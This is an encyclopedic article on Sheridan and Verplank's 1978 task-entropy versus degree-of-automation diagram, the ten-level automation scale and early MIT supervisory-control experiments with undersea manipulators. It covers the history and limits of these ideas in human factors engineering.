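# Sheridan and Verplank's task-entropy continuum and the degree of automation

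## Remote work under the sea and the idea of supervisory control

The task-entropy continuum is a diagram from human factors engineering, the study of how people and machines work together. Thomas Sheridan, a professor of mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and William Verplank, of the department's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory, drew it in 1978. It places work on two scales. Task entropy is how unpredictable a task's requirements are, from a job that can be fully specified in advance to one whose demands are unknown until they arise. The degree of automation is how much of the task the machine does, from none to all. *Superman* (Brooks and Sheridan, 1979), an MIT report that grew out of Thurston Brooks's master's thesis, reproduced the diagram with the same two scales.

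The diagram came out of the practical problem of getting work done on the sea floor. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) is a 188-page review of what engineers then knew about that problem. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and moving parts that a person controls from a distance. The review covered the vehicles, their tasks, the hardware and programming languages for controlling them, and the performance of human operators. It ended with a list of research needs. The Office of Naval Research paid for the MIT work, according to the Naval Ocean Systems Center, a Navy laboratory that was building its own manipulator for a free-swimming submersible.

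### Signal delay and the 1967 proposal

Teleoperators existed before computers were small enough to be mounted on them. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, a later chapter on research needs for space, Sheridan dates the first modern ones to about 1945, when Raymond Goertz's group at Argonne National Laboratory built mechanical arms for handling radioactive material. The operator stood outside a sealed room and moved one arm, and a linkage made a second arm inside copy the movement. Electric and hydraulic motors soon replaced the linkage, and closed-circuit television replaced the viewing window, so the operator could sit any distance away. The Navy fitted such arms to submarines, and offshore oil and cable-laying firms bought them to replace divers.

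A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so an operator on Earth who moves a mechanical arm there sees the result too late to correct the movement while making it. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how delay changed the time people needed for a simple handling task. They found that in some circumstances they could predict how long the task would take with a delay from performance measures that did not depend on delay.

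Operators working through a delay make a small move, stop, wait for the picture to catch up, and then move again. William Ferrell found that completion time rose linearly with the number of waits, and a later MIT study found the same with an arm that could take any position and orientation. The delay most affected the parts of a task that needed the most precision. This "move and wait" method works, but a job that needs fifty small corrections requires fifty waits. Engineers could not solve the problem by letting operators feel the forces on the arm because, as Sheridan explains, delayed force feedback to the operator's hand makes the arm unstable.

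In *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed giving the remote unit a computer that could make some limited decisions of its own, supervised by a person at the home base. Given an order such as "lower the hand until it touches something, then stop", the remote computer can monitor its own touch sensor and stop the hand at once, so the operator waits once for the whole order instead of once for each small movement. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) presented the same idea at NASA's annual conference on manual control that year, in *Supervisory control of manipulation*. Their MIT colleague Simon McCandlish had already tried it in simulation for the Air Force, and reported the work that April in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1967).

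Supervisory control was proposed because of signal delays in space. A computer beside the arm can also react faster than a distant person when the arm is about to hit something or drop what it holds. Sheridan counts this as an advantage even where the signal arrives instantly, and it is part of what made the idea attractive for work under water.

### What the supervisor does

In supervisory control, a person plans, instructs, monitors and intervenes while a computer carries out the detailed control. The name comes from an analogy with an office, where a manager gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions, then summarize what happened for the manager. How closely the manager must stay involved depends on how capable the staff are.

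Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a National Research Council workshop, give a strict and a looser definition of supervisory control. Under the strict definition, the computer closes a control loop through its own sensors and motors, so it acts, senses the result and acts again. The person gives it only blanket authority, setting the starting conditions and adjusting them now and then. Under the looser definition, the computer may only turn a short command into detailed movements, or condense raw data into a display, without checking the results itself. A supervisor may not be able to tell which arrangement is in use, because he or she sees and acts through the computer in both.

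The workshop divided the person's work into a cycle of five steps:

- Planning is deciding what the computer should do, including any smaller goals along the way.
- Instructing is putting that plan into the computer. Brooks and Sheridan's word for it is teaching.
- Monitoring is watching the automatic operation and making small adjustments while it continues.
- Intervening is breaking into the automatic control, to stop one task and start another or to deal with an emergency by hand.
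- Learning is drawing on the experience to plan better next time.

The steps repeat at different speeds. Watching and adjusting repeat continually, an intervention leads back to a new instruction after a while, and learning feeds into planning only over long periods. The MIT group's 1978 list had four roles and left out learning. Brooks and Sheridan add trust, since a supervisor who hands over a job must rely on the subordinate to do it without constant help. Sheridan and Hennessy say that an operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, regardless of its actual reliability, and that an operator who doubts it will spend time checking its low-level functions or take the job back.

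Supervisory control doesn't require a clever machine. The workshop's simplest example is a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to override the automatic closing of the doors. A few electrical relays serve as the computer.

A person and a computer can also divide work in two ways, which the MIT group called sharing and trading. When they share control, both work on the same task at the same time, and the computer either lightens the person's load or extends what the person could do alone. When they trade control, the person hands a task over completely, and the computer either replaces the person or serves as a backup in case the person fails. Intervention is also a trade, in which the person takes the task back from the computer.

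### Why the sea posed the problem

In 1966 the United States lost a hydrogen bomb in the sea off Palomares, Spain. It settled on a slope at the edge of an undersea canyon, with its parachute attached and drifting in the current. The crewed submersible *Alvin* became entangled while attaching a marker and afterwards kept its distance. An unmanned vehicle called CURV made the attachments and raised the bomb. Brooks and Sheridan open with this story because it showed what a remote vehicle could do where a crew was in danger. They report that the number of such vehicles in use grew from a handful to more than fifty within a decade.

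Below about 100 metres, keeping a diver or a submersible crew alive takes elaborate equipment with multiple backups, and a vehicle has to reach 6,100 metres to cover 98 per cent of the ocean floor. Brooks and Sheridan cite a record of 39 emergencies involving 22 submersibles, and high death rates among commercial divers in the North Sea. In their comparison of hourly costs for underwater welding, unmanned vehicles were the cheapest method below 40 metres.

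Brooks and Sheridan themselves point out that this comparison favors the machines, because it counts hours on the bottom and not the amount of work done in them. Divers were on average four times faster than teleoperators, so a vehicle would have to cost less than a quarter as much per hour to save money on the same job. The safety argument did not depend on cost. A person inside a submersible cannot touch, hear or handle anything outside except through equipment in the hull, and so contributes mainly eyesight and judgement. If cameras and sonar could relay the scene to the surface, the person could supply both from a ship.

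How much the vehicle should do by itself depended on its link to the operator. Brooks and Sheridan thought that a vehicle with an instant and reliable connection would need very little independence, only a few routines for chores such as fetching a tool and putting it back. But under water, mud clouded the picture, sensors broke and signals dropped out, and at such moments the vehicle had to be able to carry on, stop or return. A cable to the surface kept the connection but added weight and drag, which became serious at great depth.

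Removing the cable made the vehicle harder to control. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank describes craft that could only follow simple preset courses or home in on a target. He proposed laying a prediction of the vehicle's movement over the slow video or sonar picture. In simulation, this gave good control in conditions where steering by hand was otherwise practically impossible. Following a preset course is an example of fixed automation, in which a machine repeats operations that someone specified before the work began.

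### Nine assertions from 1978

The MIT group condensed its case for supervisory control under water into nine assertions that year. In substance they run as follows:

1. Undersea tasks demand ever more depth, sharper sensing, and faster and more accurate responses. Some are the same every time and suit fixed automation. Many differ each time, and fixed automation cannot do them.
2. Human divers are reaching their limits of depth and skill, and they pass those limits only at serious risk and expense.
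3. Teleoperators promise to carry human perception, flexibility and control into remote and dangerous places.
4. Present teleoperators sense poorly in murky water, handle objects more slowly and clumsily than human hands, and suffer from delay, noise and confusion about which way the arm is facing.
5. Computers are quickly becoming smaller and cheaper and need less power.
6. Fully autonomous robots for one-of-a-kind tasks may be appealing, but neither the robots nor the knowledge to build them exists.
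7. Undersea systems need conservative design, because unreliability is so costly.
8. The quickest and most reliable course is to add modest computer help to teleoperators and keep the person's senses, memory and judgement, at least for planning and higher-level decisions.
9. As computers improve they may take over some human functions, but they will increase the demands on others, so people and computers will need better ways of working together.

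These are engineers' judgements, and the list offers no measurements to support them. The first matters most for the diagram, which plots how predictable a task is against how far it is automated, because it uses whether a task changes from one occasion to the next to determine which machine can do it. It also combines two obstacles that Sheridan later separated when writing about space. Some tasks are too unpredictable for a special-purpose or preprogrammed machine, while others come up only once, so a device built for them would be too heavy and expensive. A task of the second kind may be perfectly predictable but still be left to humans because of the machine's weight and expense, which task entropy does not measure.

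The sixth assertion described the technology of 1978 and set no permanent limit. The ninth is bolder because it forecasts that the need for better interaction "will increase, not diminish", when most people would expect better machines to leave them less to do. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) quotes both assertions from the 1978 report. The reasoning behind the forecast is that when a computer takes over the detailed movements, someone still has to plan, instruct and check, and each of these tasks requires communication with the computer.

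### The ten-level scale

If neither a fully manual nor a fully autonomous system would work, designers needed a way to describe the systems in between. Sheridan and Verplank listed ten ways a person and a computer can divide one decision. The table follows the condensed wording that Johnson and colleagues print, which comes from a version that Sheridan and two co-authors published in 2000.

| Level | Who does what |
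|---|---|
| 1 | The person makes every decision and takes every action, with no help |
| 2 | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts and always tells the person afterwards |
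| 8 | The computer acts and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | The computer acts and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer decides everything, acts and ignores the person |

The largest change comes between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, nothing happens unless the operator chooses or approves it, so the work stops if the operator is inattentive. At level 6, the action goes ahead if the operator does not respond. From level 7 upwards, the operator can no longer intervene beforehand, and the levels differ only in what the operator finds out.

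Johnson and colleagues describe the 1978 original as a three-page table with one column for the person's functions and another for the computer's. Arrows between the columns showed how one step led to the next. The table broke a decision into requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the other party what happened. A footnote allowed for further combinations. The condensed list omits the person's column and has ten descriptions of what the computer does.

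It also drops the title, which limited the scale to "a single elemental decisive step". Level 10 in the original therefore means that the computer has full control of one such step. Removing a nut from a bolt on the sea floor takes many steps, such as deciding which nut to remove, how to approach it, how hard to grip, and when to stop turning. An operator might choose the nut unaided, at level 1, and leave the grip entirely to the computer, at level 10. No single level describes the whole job, although later researchers often used the levels as if one could.

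## The diagram: how predictable a task is against how far it is automated

The ten-level scale describes how a person and a computer can divide a decision, whatever the decision is about. Sheridan and Verplank's diagram adds a scale for how predictable the task is, so that a designer can compare the division of labor with that predictability.

The diagram is a square, with the degree of automation on the horizontal axis and task entropy on the vertical axis. In the version that Brooks and Sheridan adapted from the 1978 report, the horizontal axis runs from "entirely manual" at the left to "entirely automated" at the right, and the vertical axis runs from "prespecified" at the bottom to "unpredictable" at the top. Every job has a place in the square, higher up if it is less predictable and further right if a machine does more of it.

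Sheridan returned to the diagram in 1987 and 1992. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army report on air defense, adapted the 1992 version. Its horizontal labels are nearly the same, but the vertical axis starts at "deterministic" instead of "prespecified". A task is prespecified if someone has set out its requirements in advance. It is deterministic if its course follows completely from its starting conditions, whether or not anyone has worked it out. In a keynote address that Parker and Weisbin published in *1988 Workshop on Human-Machine Symbiotic Systems Proceedings*, Sheridan gave a tumbling satellite as an example of a purely deterministic situation. Someone must still measure the satellite's spin before a robot arm can catch it by following a preset path.

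### The corners and the points between them

The names of the corners come from the 2005 version:

| | Entirely manual | Entirely automated |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | Creative work | Ultimate robot |
| Prespecified | Menial labor | Clockwork |

Menial labor is work that a person does by hand although every step is known beforehand. Hawley and colleagues argue that a person adds little to such work, because a computer can carry out fully specified operations faster and more reliably. They note that people long saw replacing it as ennobling, since it freed workers from drudgery. One-off jobs can stay in this corner of the diagram because a machine for them would cost too much.

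At the clockwork corner, a machine does the same predictable work without help. A clockmaker settles every movement of the clock in advance, and fixed automation in a factory works the same way. Brooks and Sheridan wrote in 1979 that in most or all industrial tasks, the part was always in the same place at a set time and the arm always made the same joint movements. Part of the predictability therefore came from the factory rather than the robot. An engineer can bolt a part into a fixture, which lowers the task's entropy so that a simple machine can do it, but can't arrange the sea floor in this way.

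Creative work is unpredictable work that a person does unaided, while the ultimate robot would do equally unpredictable work with no human help. Hawley and colleagues label this corner of the diagram "ultimate robot" in their figure but call it "perfect robot" in their text.

Their figure also marks three positions between the corners: present robots (those of about 1992), surgery and supervisory control. Surgery is toward the unpredictable end. Nautilus' *Will robot surgeons ever be creative* recounts a 2015 conversation in which the roboticist Ken Goldberg pointed out that surgeons keep devising new instruments and new ways of doing things. Judging by the machines of that time, he called the idea of a robot substituting for surgeons "a real stretch". The same article describes surgeons who guide a robot through a patient's mouth and remove a tumor with a laser. That robot is a teleoperator.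 Surgeons can use it to reach places they could not reach before, but they still do the improvising, so the operation stays well to the left of the diagram despite the advanced machinery.

Supervisory control covers jobs that mix predictable and unpredictable parts. For example, finding a damaged valve may be highly unpredictable, even though turning its handle is routine. In the system that Brooks and Sheridan describe in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, the operator handles the high-level functions connected with the unpredictable parts of a task, and the machine performs the better-defined subtasks. A single point on the diagram therefore hides differences between the parts of a job, as does a single level on the ten-level scale.

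### The frontier

The frontier is the line on the diagram marking the most unpredictable work that current machines can do at each degree of automation. It should slope downward from left to right. Near the left edge the machine does very little, and the person can deal with whatever comes up, so together they can do highly unpredictable work. Near the right edge nobody is there to help the machine, so it can do only what its designers prepared it for. An arm that an operator steers by hand can take a nut off a bolt wherever the bolt happens to be. The same arm repeating recorded movements can do this only if the bolt is exactly where it was during the recording.

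According to Hawley and colleagues, Sheridan regarded supervisory control as this line and thought it was gradually advancing toward the perfect robot in the upper right corner. On that view, the work under supervisory control changes as machines improve. Some of it can start to run unattended, while tasks that once had to be done by hand can come under supervision.

Hawley and colleagues attribute the advance to developments in information, sensor and display technologies. Sensors let a machine find out during the work what its designers could not tell it beforehand, such as where the bolt is. Faster computers let it act on that information in time. Displays help the person supervising the machine. A clearer picture of the sea floor lets a supervisor direct a machine through less predictable work, but it doesn't help a machine that has no supervisor. Better displays should therefore raise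 the middle of the frontier but not its right-hand end.

Hawley and colleagues suggest that a general theory of supervisory control may be difficult to derive, since what the person should do depends on what machines can do, which changes over time.

### Why people keep the unpredictable work

Brooks and Sheridan quote Sheridan's summary of the reasoning: "We automate what we understand and can predict", and we hope that the human supervisor will take care of the rest. A machine acts on instructions that its designers prepare before the work begins, so the designers have to foresee a situation and know the right response to it. If either is missing, the machine has no suitable instruction to follow, and someone present during the work has to decide what to do.

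How much the designers must foresee depends on the kind of instruction they give. In his 1988 keynote, Sheridan described three ways to teach a robot. The most detailed is to demonstrate a procedure or specify it point by point. Another is to give a few key points and let the robot get from one to the next by criteria agreed beforehand, much as an air traffic controller directs a pilot. The last is to state the goal, the obstacles and the criteria, and let the robot find its own path. A robot that can work from a goal doesn't need each movement specified in advance, so it can cope with a less predictable task, though someone must still state the goal correctly.

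Machine learning loosens the requirement further. Participants in the same workshop concluded that learning is useful when people cannot program a machine completely in advance. They thought a human could serve as a model whose performance the machine copies, or as a teacher who watches the machine's attempts and corrects them. A machine that learns from examples may acquire a skill that nobody could have written down as rules. "What we can predict" then has to include whatever resembles the examples closely enough, and it is hard to say in advance how close that must be.

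Another gap in the argument is that it explains why a machine may fail at unpredictable work but does not establish that a person will succeed. Sheridan's word was "hope". Parker and Weisbin record that some participants raised the case of the *Vincennes*, the US Navy cruiser that had shot down an Iranian airliner that year after mistaking it for a military aircraft. They saw it as an example of people failing under extreme stress and overload, and suggested that in such conditions it might be better for the automated part of a system to have ultimate control. The participants generally agreed that nobody yet knew how to decide when that should happen.

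### Four ways a task can be unpredictable

A task can be unpredictable in at least four ways, which the vertical axis shows as a single quantity. Designers can prepare for some of these much better than others.

Sometimes the only uncertainty is which of several familiar jobs comes next. A vehicle may have to open a valve, remove a nut or take a mud sample, in an unknown order. If engineers have written a routine for each job, all that remains is to select the right one, which an operator can do by pressing a button or a sensor can do by reading a label.

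In other cases the job is certain but its details are not. Brooks and Sheridan give the example of taking a pen out of a shirt pocket. If the pocket is your own, the arm movements are the same wherever you stand, but if it is a friend's, they depend on where the friend is. They call the first an absolute task, which needs no information about the surroundings, and the second a relative task, which can't begin until someone or something has located the object. Many undersea jobs are relative, because engineers know in advance how to turn a nut but not where it will be.

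Brooks and Sheridan's solution relies on the fact that the movements of a relative task keep the same relationship to one another. Suppose an operator teaches an arm to unscrew a nut, and the computer records the hand's position and direction at each stage as P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, measured from the vehicle. Each P is a table of numbers, a matrix, which combines a displacement with a rotation. The computer then works out each later stage as seen from the first:

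Rₖ = P₁⁻¹Pₖ

The next nut may be somewhere else and at a different angle. Once the hand is in place on it, at a new starting position Q₁, the computer obtains every later position from

Qₖ = Q₁Rₖ

and calculates the joint angles that will bring the hand there. The same program can scrape an upright pipe or a tilted one. The only thing missing beforehand was the starting position, and a person can supply it. Brooks and Sheridan expected that computer vision would be too complicated, unreliable and expensive to locate tasks in arbitrary surroundings for many years.

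Conditions can also change during the work. Brooks and Sheridan compare putting a coin into a drinks machine with putting one into a turnstile while walking through it. In the second case the slot moves relative to the body throughout the action, as a pipe does when a submersible drifts beside it. A machine working on the pipe must keep measuring the movement and correcting for it, even if it starts in the correct position. Designers cannot know which way the current will push, but they can write a rule for responding to a push. Similarly, if they don't know how many turns a nut will take, they can have the arm pull gently after each turn to check whether the nut is free.

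A stored routine doesn't help when a job requires something nobody included in it. A general routine for lifting objects off the sea floor would probably have had no step for the parachute on the Palomares bomb. Even if the sensors had detected the parachute, the program might have had nothing to indicate that it mattered. Sheridan thought people had their clearest advantage in situations like this. In the 1988 keynote, he rated them much better than computers at second-guessing which hard-to-model variables are relevant.

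The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen drew a similar distinction between kinds of human behavior, and Hawley and colleagues apply it to automation. In rule-based behavior, an operator recognizes a situation and follows a stored rule for it. When no rule is available, the operator turns to knowledge-based behavior, reasoning from goals and an understanding of the system. Hawley and colleagues wrote in 2005 that operators and computers could share the rule-based work, but that knowledge-based work belonged to the operator almost by definition. That definition is too strong, because whether a computer can respond sensibly without a stored rule depends on the computers available, and the frontier of automation was expected to move.

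### What Shannon's formula can and cannot measure

The word "entropy" suggests that someone could calculate the height of a task on the diagram. Neither reproduced version has a numerical scale, and the following calculation is only an illustration of what one might look like. It uses the formula that the mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1948 for the average uncertainty of a set of possible events:

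H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each event, and Σ means to add up the results for all events. The answer is in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, which a single yes-or-no question can settle.

Imagine a robot that has routines for four jobs: opening a valve, removing a nut, taking a sample and scraping a pipe. The formula gives these values for three different mixes of work:

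| Mix of jobs | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same job | −1 × log₂ 1 | 0 bits |
| 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent | (0.7 × 0.515) + 3 × (0.1 × 3.322) | 1.36 bits |
| 25 per cent each | 4 × (0.25 × 2) | 2 bits |

In the uneven mix, the common job gives little information each time it appears, because it is expected. Each rare job gives more, 3.32 bits, but appears only one time in ten. When the four jobs are equally common, it always takes two yes-or-no questions to find out which is next. If the robot's mix of jobs changes, the entropy of the mix changes too, even though the robot is the same.

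The formula can also include the details of a job if someone can list them. If each of the four equally likely jobs can occur at any of eight equally likely angles, there are 32 combinations and the entropy rises from 2 bits to 5. The result therefore depends on how finely one divides up the work. If one counts only the names of jobs, a robot whose job is always "inspect the hull" scores zero, however varied the damage it may find.

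A task with high entropy is not necessarily hard to automate. A sorting machine that reads labels can handle thousands of equally likely destinations because its designers have listed every one and provided a response to it. Shannon's formula measures uncertainty about which item on a list will come up. Designers also need to know whether the machine has a good response to each item, which they can't tell from the probabilities alone.

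Unlisted jobs cause the most serious difficulty. The probabilities have to add up to one, so anyone who applies the formula to four jobs has assumed that a fifth will never occur. If a category called "something else" takes up 5 per cent of the work and the four known jobs share the rest equally, the entropy rises only from 2 bits to about 2.19. Yet that 5 per cent may contain every job the robot cannot do, because the calculation includes how often something unexpected happens but not what it will require. Researchers later tried other ways of measuring the unpredictability of work. For example, *Principle of Least Psychomotor Action* (Fox and Kotelba, 2018) applied entropy to human, cyborg and robot workers.

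### Description, forecast or design rule

People can read the diagram as a description of how work is divided, a forecast of what machines will do, or advice to designers. Each reading needs a different kind of evidence.

To use the diagram as a description, one needs a way to place real tasks on both axes. A rough ranking would be enough if different people ranked the same tasks alike, but this is difficult because the vertical axis has been defined in different ways. Brooks and Sheridan's caption refers to task predictability. Hawley and colleagues describe the axis as the complexity and unpredictability of the job situation, but then define entropy as the level of uncertainty in the operating environment. Depending on the definition, a mechanical clock could go near the top or near the bottom, because it is complex but very predictable. So could a chess game, because the player sits in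 a quiet room but cannot know what the opponent will do.

Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report examined how operators' control depended on the degree of automation, the demands of the task, and how closely sensing and control were integrated. The diagram has no axis for this integration, although two vehicles at the same point on it could perform very differently if one had much better sensors.

The diagram predicts the direction of automation but not its timing. To test the prediction, someone would have to list the tasks now beyond the frontier and check later whether machines had come to do them with less help. The record so far favors the predicted direction and counts against a fixed frontier. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What will remain for people to do* argues that experts have repeatedly drawn fixed lines between what machines can and cannot do, and that technology has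 repeatedly crossed them. Economists, for example, separated "routine" from "non-routine" tasks, a distinction close to Sheridan's vertical axis, and assumed that machines could do only the routine ones. The essay recommends assuming "task encroachment" instead, a gradual and unpredictable but relentless spread of machines into human work.

The speed of the advance is much less certain. In his essay *Automation*, Sheridan described the field as being in a stage of "awkward adolescence" and listed unfulfilled promises, including versatile factory robots and artificial intelligence for medical diagnosis and translation. Computers now translate routinely, so at least one of those promises has since been fulfilled.

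Sheridan was also unsure that the frontier would ever reach the corner. In 1988 he suggested that the ultimate reason to keep human operators might be to choose between conflicting objectives, such as finishing a repair sooner and limiting the risk to a vehicle. He thought everything else might eventually be automated, though he doubted it would come to that. Four years earlier, Sheridan and Hennessy had argued that supervisory systems can never be completely closed, because the supervisor must be able to set subgoals. Better sensors and faster computers would not remove this limit, because even a machine that could do any job would need to get its purposes from somewhere, and people may want to keep the right to change them.

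The diagram is weakest as a design rule. The simplest rule would be to automate everything below the frontier. Hawley and colleagues trace a similar policy to Alphonse Chapanis, a pioneer of human factors engineering, whose 1970 approach they sum up as "Let the machine do it." Its defenders argued that making machines more reliable costs less than doing the same for people, and that many systems perform better overall when machines do most of the work.

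This policy leaves people with whatever is too hard or too expensive to automate, and those tasks may not form a sensible job. Operators who mostly watch a screen have difficulty staying alert for more than about half an hour when little is happening. If their remaining duties have no connecting logic, they may also never form a clear idea of how the whole process works, which they will need when the machine fails. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) similarly calls "automate on every feasible occasion" a poor rule that may even harm a system's overall capacity to respond. It adds that turning people from active controllers into passive monitors is a particular problem when society still holds them responsible for the results.

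Some predictable tasks should stay with people for reasons unrelated to ability. Hawley and colleagues give the example of launching nuclear missiles. It would be totally unacceptable to let a computer do this without human consent, however exactly the procedure could be specified. The consequences of an error matter here, and the diagram has no axis for them.

Designers have had little established theory to replace the simple rule. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people and machines each do better, and textbooks still printed his list half a century later. Neville Moray, who took part in Sheridan and Hennessy's workshop, observed in 1990 that such lists had rapidly gone out of date as machines improved. The workshop had concluded that researchers knew little about how best to allocate functions between people and computers. Researchers would have to measure how well a person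 and a machine perform together at different degrees of automation, on tasks that vary in how fully they can be specified beforehand, to turn the diagram into a design rule.

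## The first experiments at MIT, 1979 to 1982

Thurston Brooks built a system to test whether dividing a job between a person and a computer helped. He called it SUPERMAN, from "supervisory manipulation". It consisted of a pair of mechanical arms from Argonne National Laboratory, a minicomputer with 64 kilobytes of memory and a box of buttons. The operator moved the master arm by hand. The slave arm, which had six joints and a gripper, did the work behind a curtain, so the operator could see it only on television screens. When the operator pressed a button, the computer took over the slave arm and ran a stored program.

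### Where the work is and whether it moves

To decide what the computer could do, Brooks and Sheridan combined their distinction between absolute and relative tasks with a second one. A task is fixed if the work stays still in relation to the base of the arm during the job, and moving if it does not. The two distinctions are independent of each other, so there are four combinations:

| | Fixed | Moving |
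|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Taking a tool from a rack attached to the vehicle | Taking a part from a conveyor belt that delivers it in the same way every time |
| Relative | Loosening a nut on a wellhead after the vehicle has settled on the seabed beside it | Loosening a nut that the vehicle can reach only while it floats and drifts |

Each combination needs different engineering. For the tool rack, someone can record the joint angles once and the computer can replay them. The conveyor belt also requires the right timing. Even a rack shifts slightly, so SUPERMAN's tool programs recorded its latest position on each visit and used that position on the next.

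For a nut on a wellhead, the result depends on how accurately the operator places the hand at the start. A small error in the hand's angle may not matter on a nut, but on a long pipe the error grows with distance until the scraper no longer follows the surface. Brooks's colleague Ofer Gneezy suggested mounting a tool handle permanently on the work. His suggestion led to a plug that slid into a socket and forced the hand into the correct position. Someone has to install the socket beforehand, so it removes some of the unpredictability from the site, as a fixture does in a factory.

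When the vehicle drifts, a correct starting position soon becomes wrong. Many operators ignored the problem. Others had the vehicle grab the structure it was working on, but sometimes there was nothing strong enough to hold. Brooks and Sheridan proposed connecting the vehicle to the work with a second, jointed arm fitted with position sensors. The joints would bend as the vehicle moved, and the computer could use their angles to correct the working arm. They also considered lasers, sonar and machine vision for the same purpose but thought the jointed arm would be cheaper.

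They also imagined dropping a fleet of such vehicles overboard, plugging each one in and leaving it to finish its job. A person would still have to find the work and make the connection, but the vehicle could then work alone for long periods because the connection would continuously supply the information that was missing beforehand.

### The nut-removal program

Brooks wrote the programs by moving the arm through the required positions and pressing buttons to record them. For the nut, the program ran as follows:

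1. Take the hand's present position as the starting position, and grip the nut with a set force.
2. Turn the hand 180 degrees.
3. Pull back a short distance along the bolt and check the force.
4. If the force is above a set limit, the nut is still on the bolt. Move the hand forward again, let go, return to the starting position and repeat from the grip.
5. If the force is below the limit, the nut is free. Carry it to the box, drop it in and return the arm to where the operator left it.

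Brooks and Sheridan described the operator as telling the computer, "Here is the nut - now take it off". The operator decided that the nut should be removed and supplied its position and angle by placing the hand on it. The programmer had already specified the turn, grip, pull and force limit, as well as the fixed position of the box.

The program gave the nut a half turn and a pull, and repeated this until the force dropped. The same instructions therefore worked for a short thread or a long one, without a preset number of turns.

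The force test depended on the programmer anticipating the possible outcomes. It treated any low force as a sign that the nut was free, but the hand would also meet little resistance if it had slipped off the nut. The arm had no force sensor in its hand, so the computer estimated the force by comparing each joint's commanded position with its actual position. Brooks and Sheridan recommended wrist sensors for future systems.

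A program for putting on a bolt had a longer list of outcomes, all thought of beforehand. If the bolt became too hard to turn during the first full turn, the threads had crossed. If it came away easily when the arm pulled on it after that turn, the threads had not engaged. Otherwise, the arm kept turning the bolt until it was tight. Brooks and Sheridan called this program particularly sophisticated because it could recognize three results.

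### Six tasks and four kinds of manual control

Brooks chose six tasks to represent work under water:

- Tool retrieval: take a tool from the rack, seat it properly in the hand and bring it back.
- Tool return: put the tool back on two pins, each an eighth of an inch wide.
- Nut removal: find a nut, take it off and avoid dropping it.
- Sampling: pick up 13 scattered blocks and put each in one of two buckets according to its size.
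- Valve operation: find a valve and open or close it.
- Digging: fill a bucket with plastic beads, which stood in for soil, using a shovel.

Brooks compared computer help with four kinds of manual control. In master-slave control with force feedback, the slave arm copied the operator's movements, and the operator felt resistance when the arm touched something. Without force feedback, the arm still copied the movements, but the operator felt no resistance. With a joystick, the operator commanded the arm's speed instead of its position. With switches, the operator also commanded speed, but for only one direction or rotation at a time. He ranked them in this order, from simplest to most complex for the operator.

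Operators worked with either one camera view or two. Brooks timed them, counted errors such as collisions and dropped tools, and told them to give speed and accuracy equal weight. He offered the four trained subjects bonuses for the best combined results.

These four had about 20 hours of practice each, and two untrained subjects had three hours. Brooks was the experienced subject, with more than 200 hours. Each task in the main comparison had only three subjects, except for the valve and digging tasks, which had one. That subject must have been Brooks, since he performed all six tasks. Individual ability also varied widely. After five minutes of practice, one newcomer was faster than Brooks and made fewer errors.

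A full set of trials would have taken 1,120 runs, and Brooks reduced it to 680. Part of the saving came from calculating the times for computer help on the nut and valve tasks instead of measuring them:

total time = time for the person to place the hand + time for the computer to do the rest

He measured how long people took to reach the nut or valve when doing the whole job by hand, then added the computer's constant working time. The calculation assumes that people would position the hand just as quickly when setting it up for the computer, although the computer may need a more exact position. For these two tasks, he counted only the collisions people had while reaching the nut or valve as expected errors under computer help, so the figures leave out any mistakes the computer might have made afterwards.

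### Where computer help saved time

Brooks and Sheridan's main conclusion was that supervisory control improved on every kind of manual control except master-slave with force feedback. The results for individual tasks are less uniform:

| Task | What the operator supplied | Manual modes that supervisory control did not speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Tool retrieval | A button press | Master-slave with force feedback |
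| Tool return | A button press | Master-slave with force feedback |
| Nut removal | Position and angle of the nut | Master-slave with force feedback |
| Valve operation | Position of the valve, and whether to open or close it | None with one camera view; the simpler modes with two |
| Sampling | Position of each block and choice of bucket | Both master-slave modes |
| Digging | Where to dig | Both master-slave modes |

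Master-slave control without force feedback was therefore also faster than computer help for sampling and digging. An operator needs little sense of the arm's resistance to pick up a block, but has to feel whether a nut is still attached when removing it.

Brooks and Sheridan reported the results as two sets of ratios. For one set, they divided the time for each manual mode by the time for master-slave control with force feedback. These ratios were lowest for master-slave control without force feedback, higher for the joystick and highest for the switches. Within a task, each ratio was roughly the same for trained and untrained people, so poorer controls slowed both groups by about the same proportion.

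The ratios tended to be higher for tasks in which the operator had to control more kinds of movement. Once the hand was on a valve, the operator only had to turn it. A nut also had to be pulled, and sampling involved moving the hand in three directions. Taking the tools off their rack required all six of the arm's movements, because Brooks had designed them that way.

The other set divided the time for each manual mode by the time with computer help, so a ratio above one meant that the computer saved time. The gains were largest for tool retrieval and return, where the operator only had to press a button. Untrained people gained more than trained people because their manual times were longer, while the computer took the same time to do its part for both groups.

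The computer's constant speed also explains why the computer helped most when the manual controls were poor. An operator with switches had to break a diagonal movement into separate parts, while the computer could move all six joints at once and time them to stop together.

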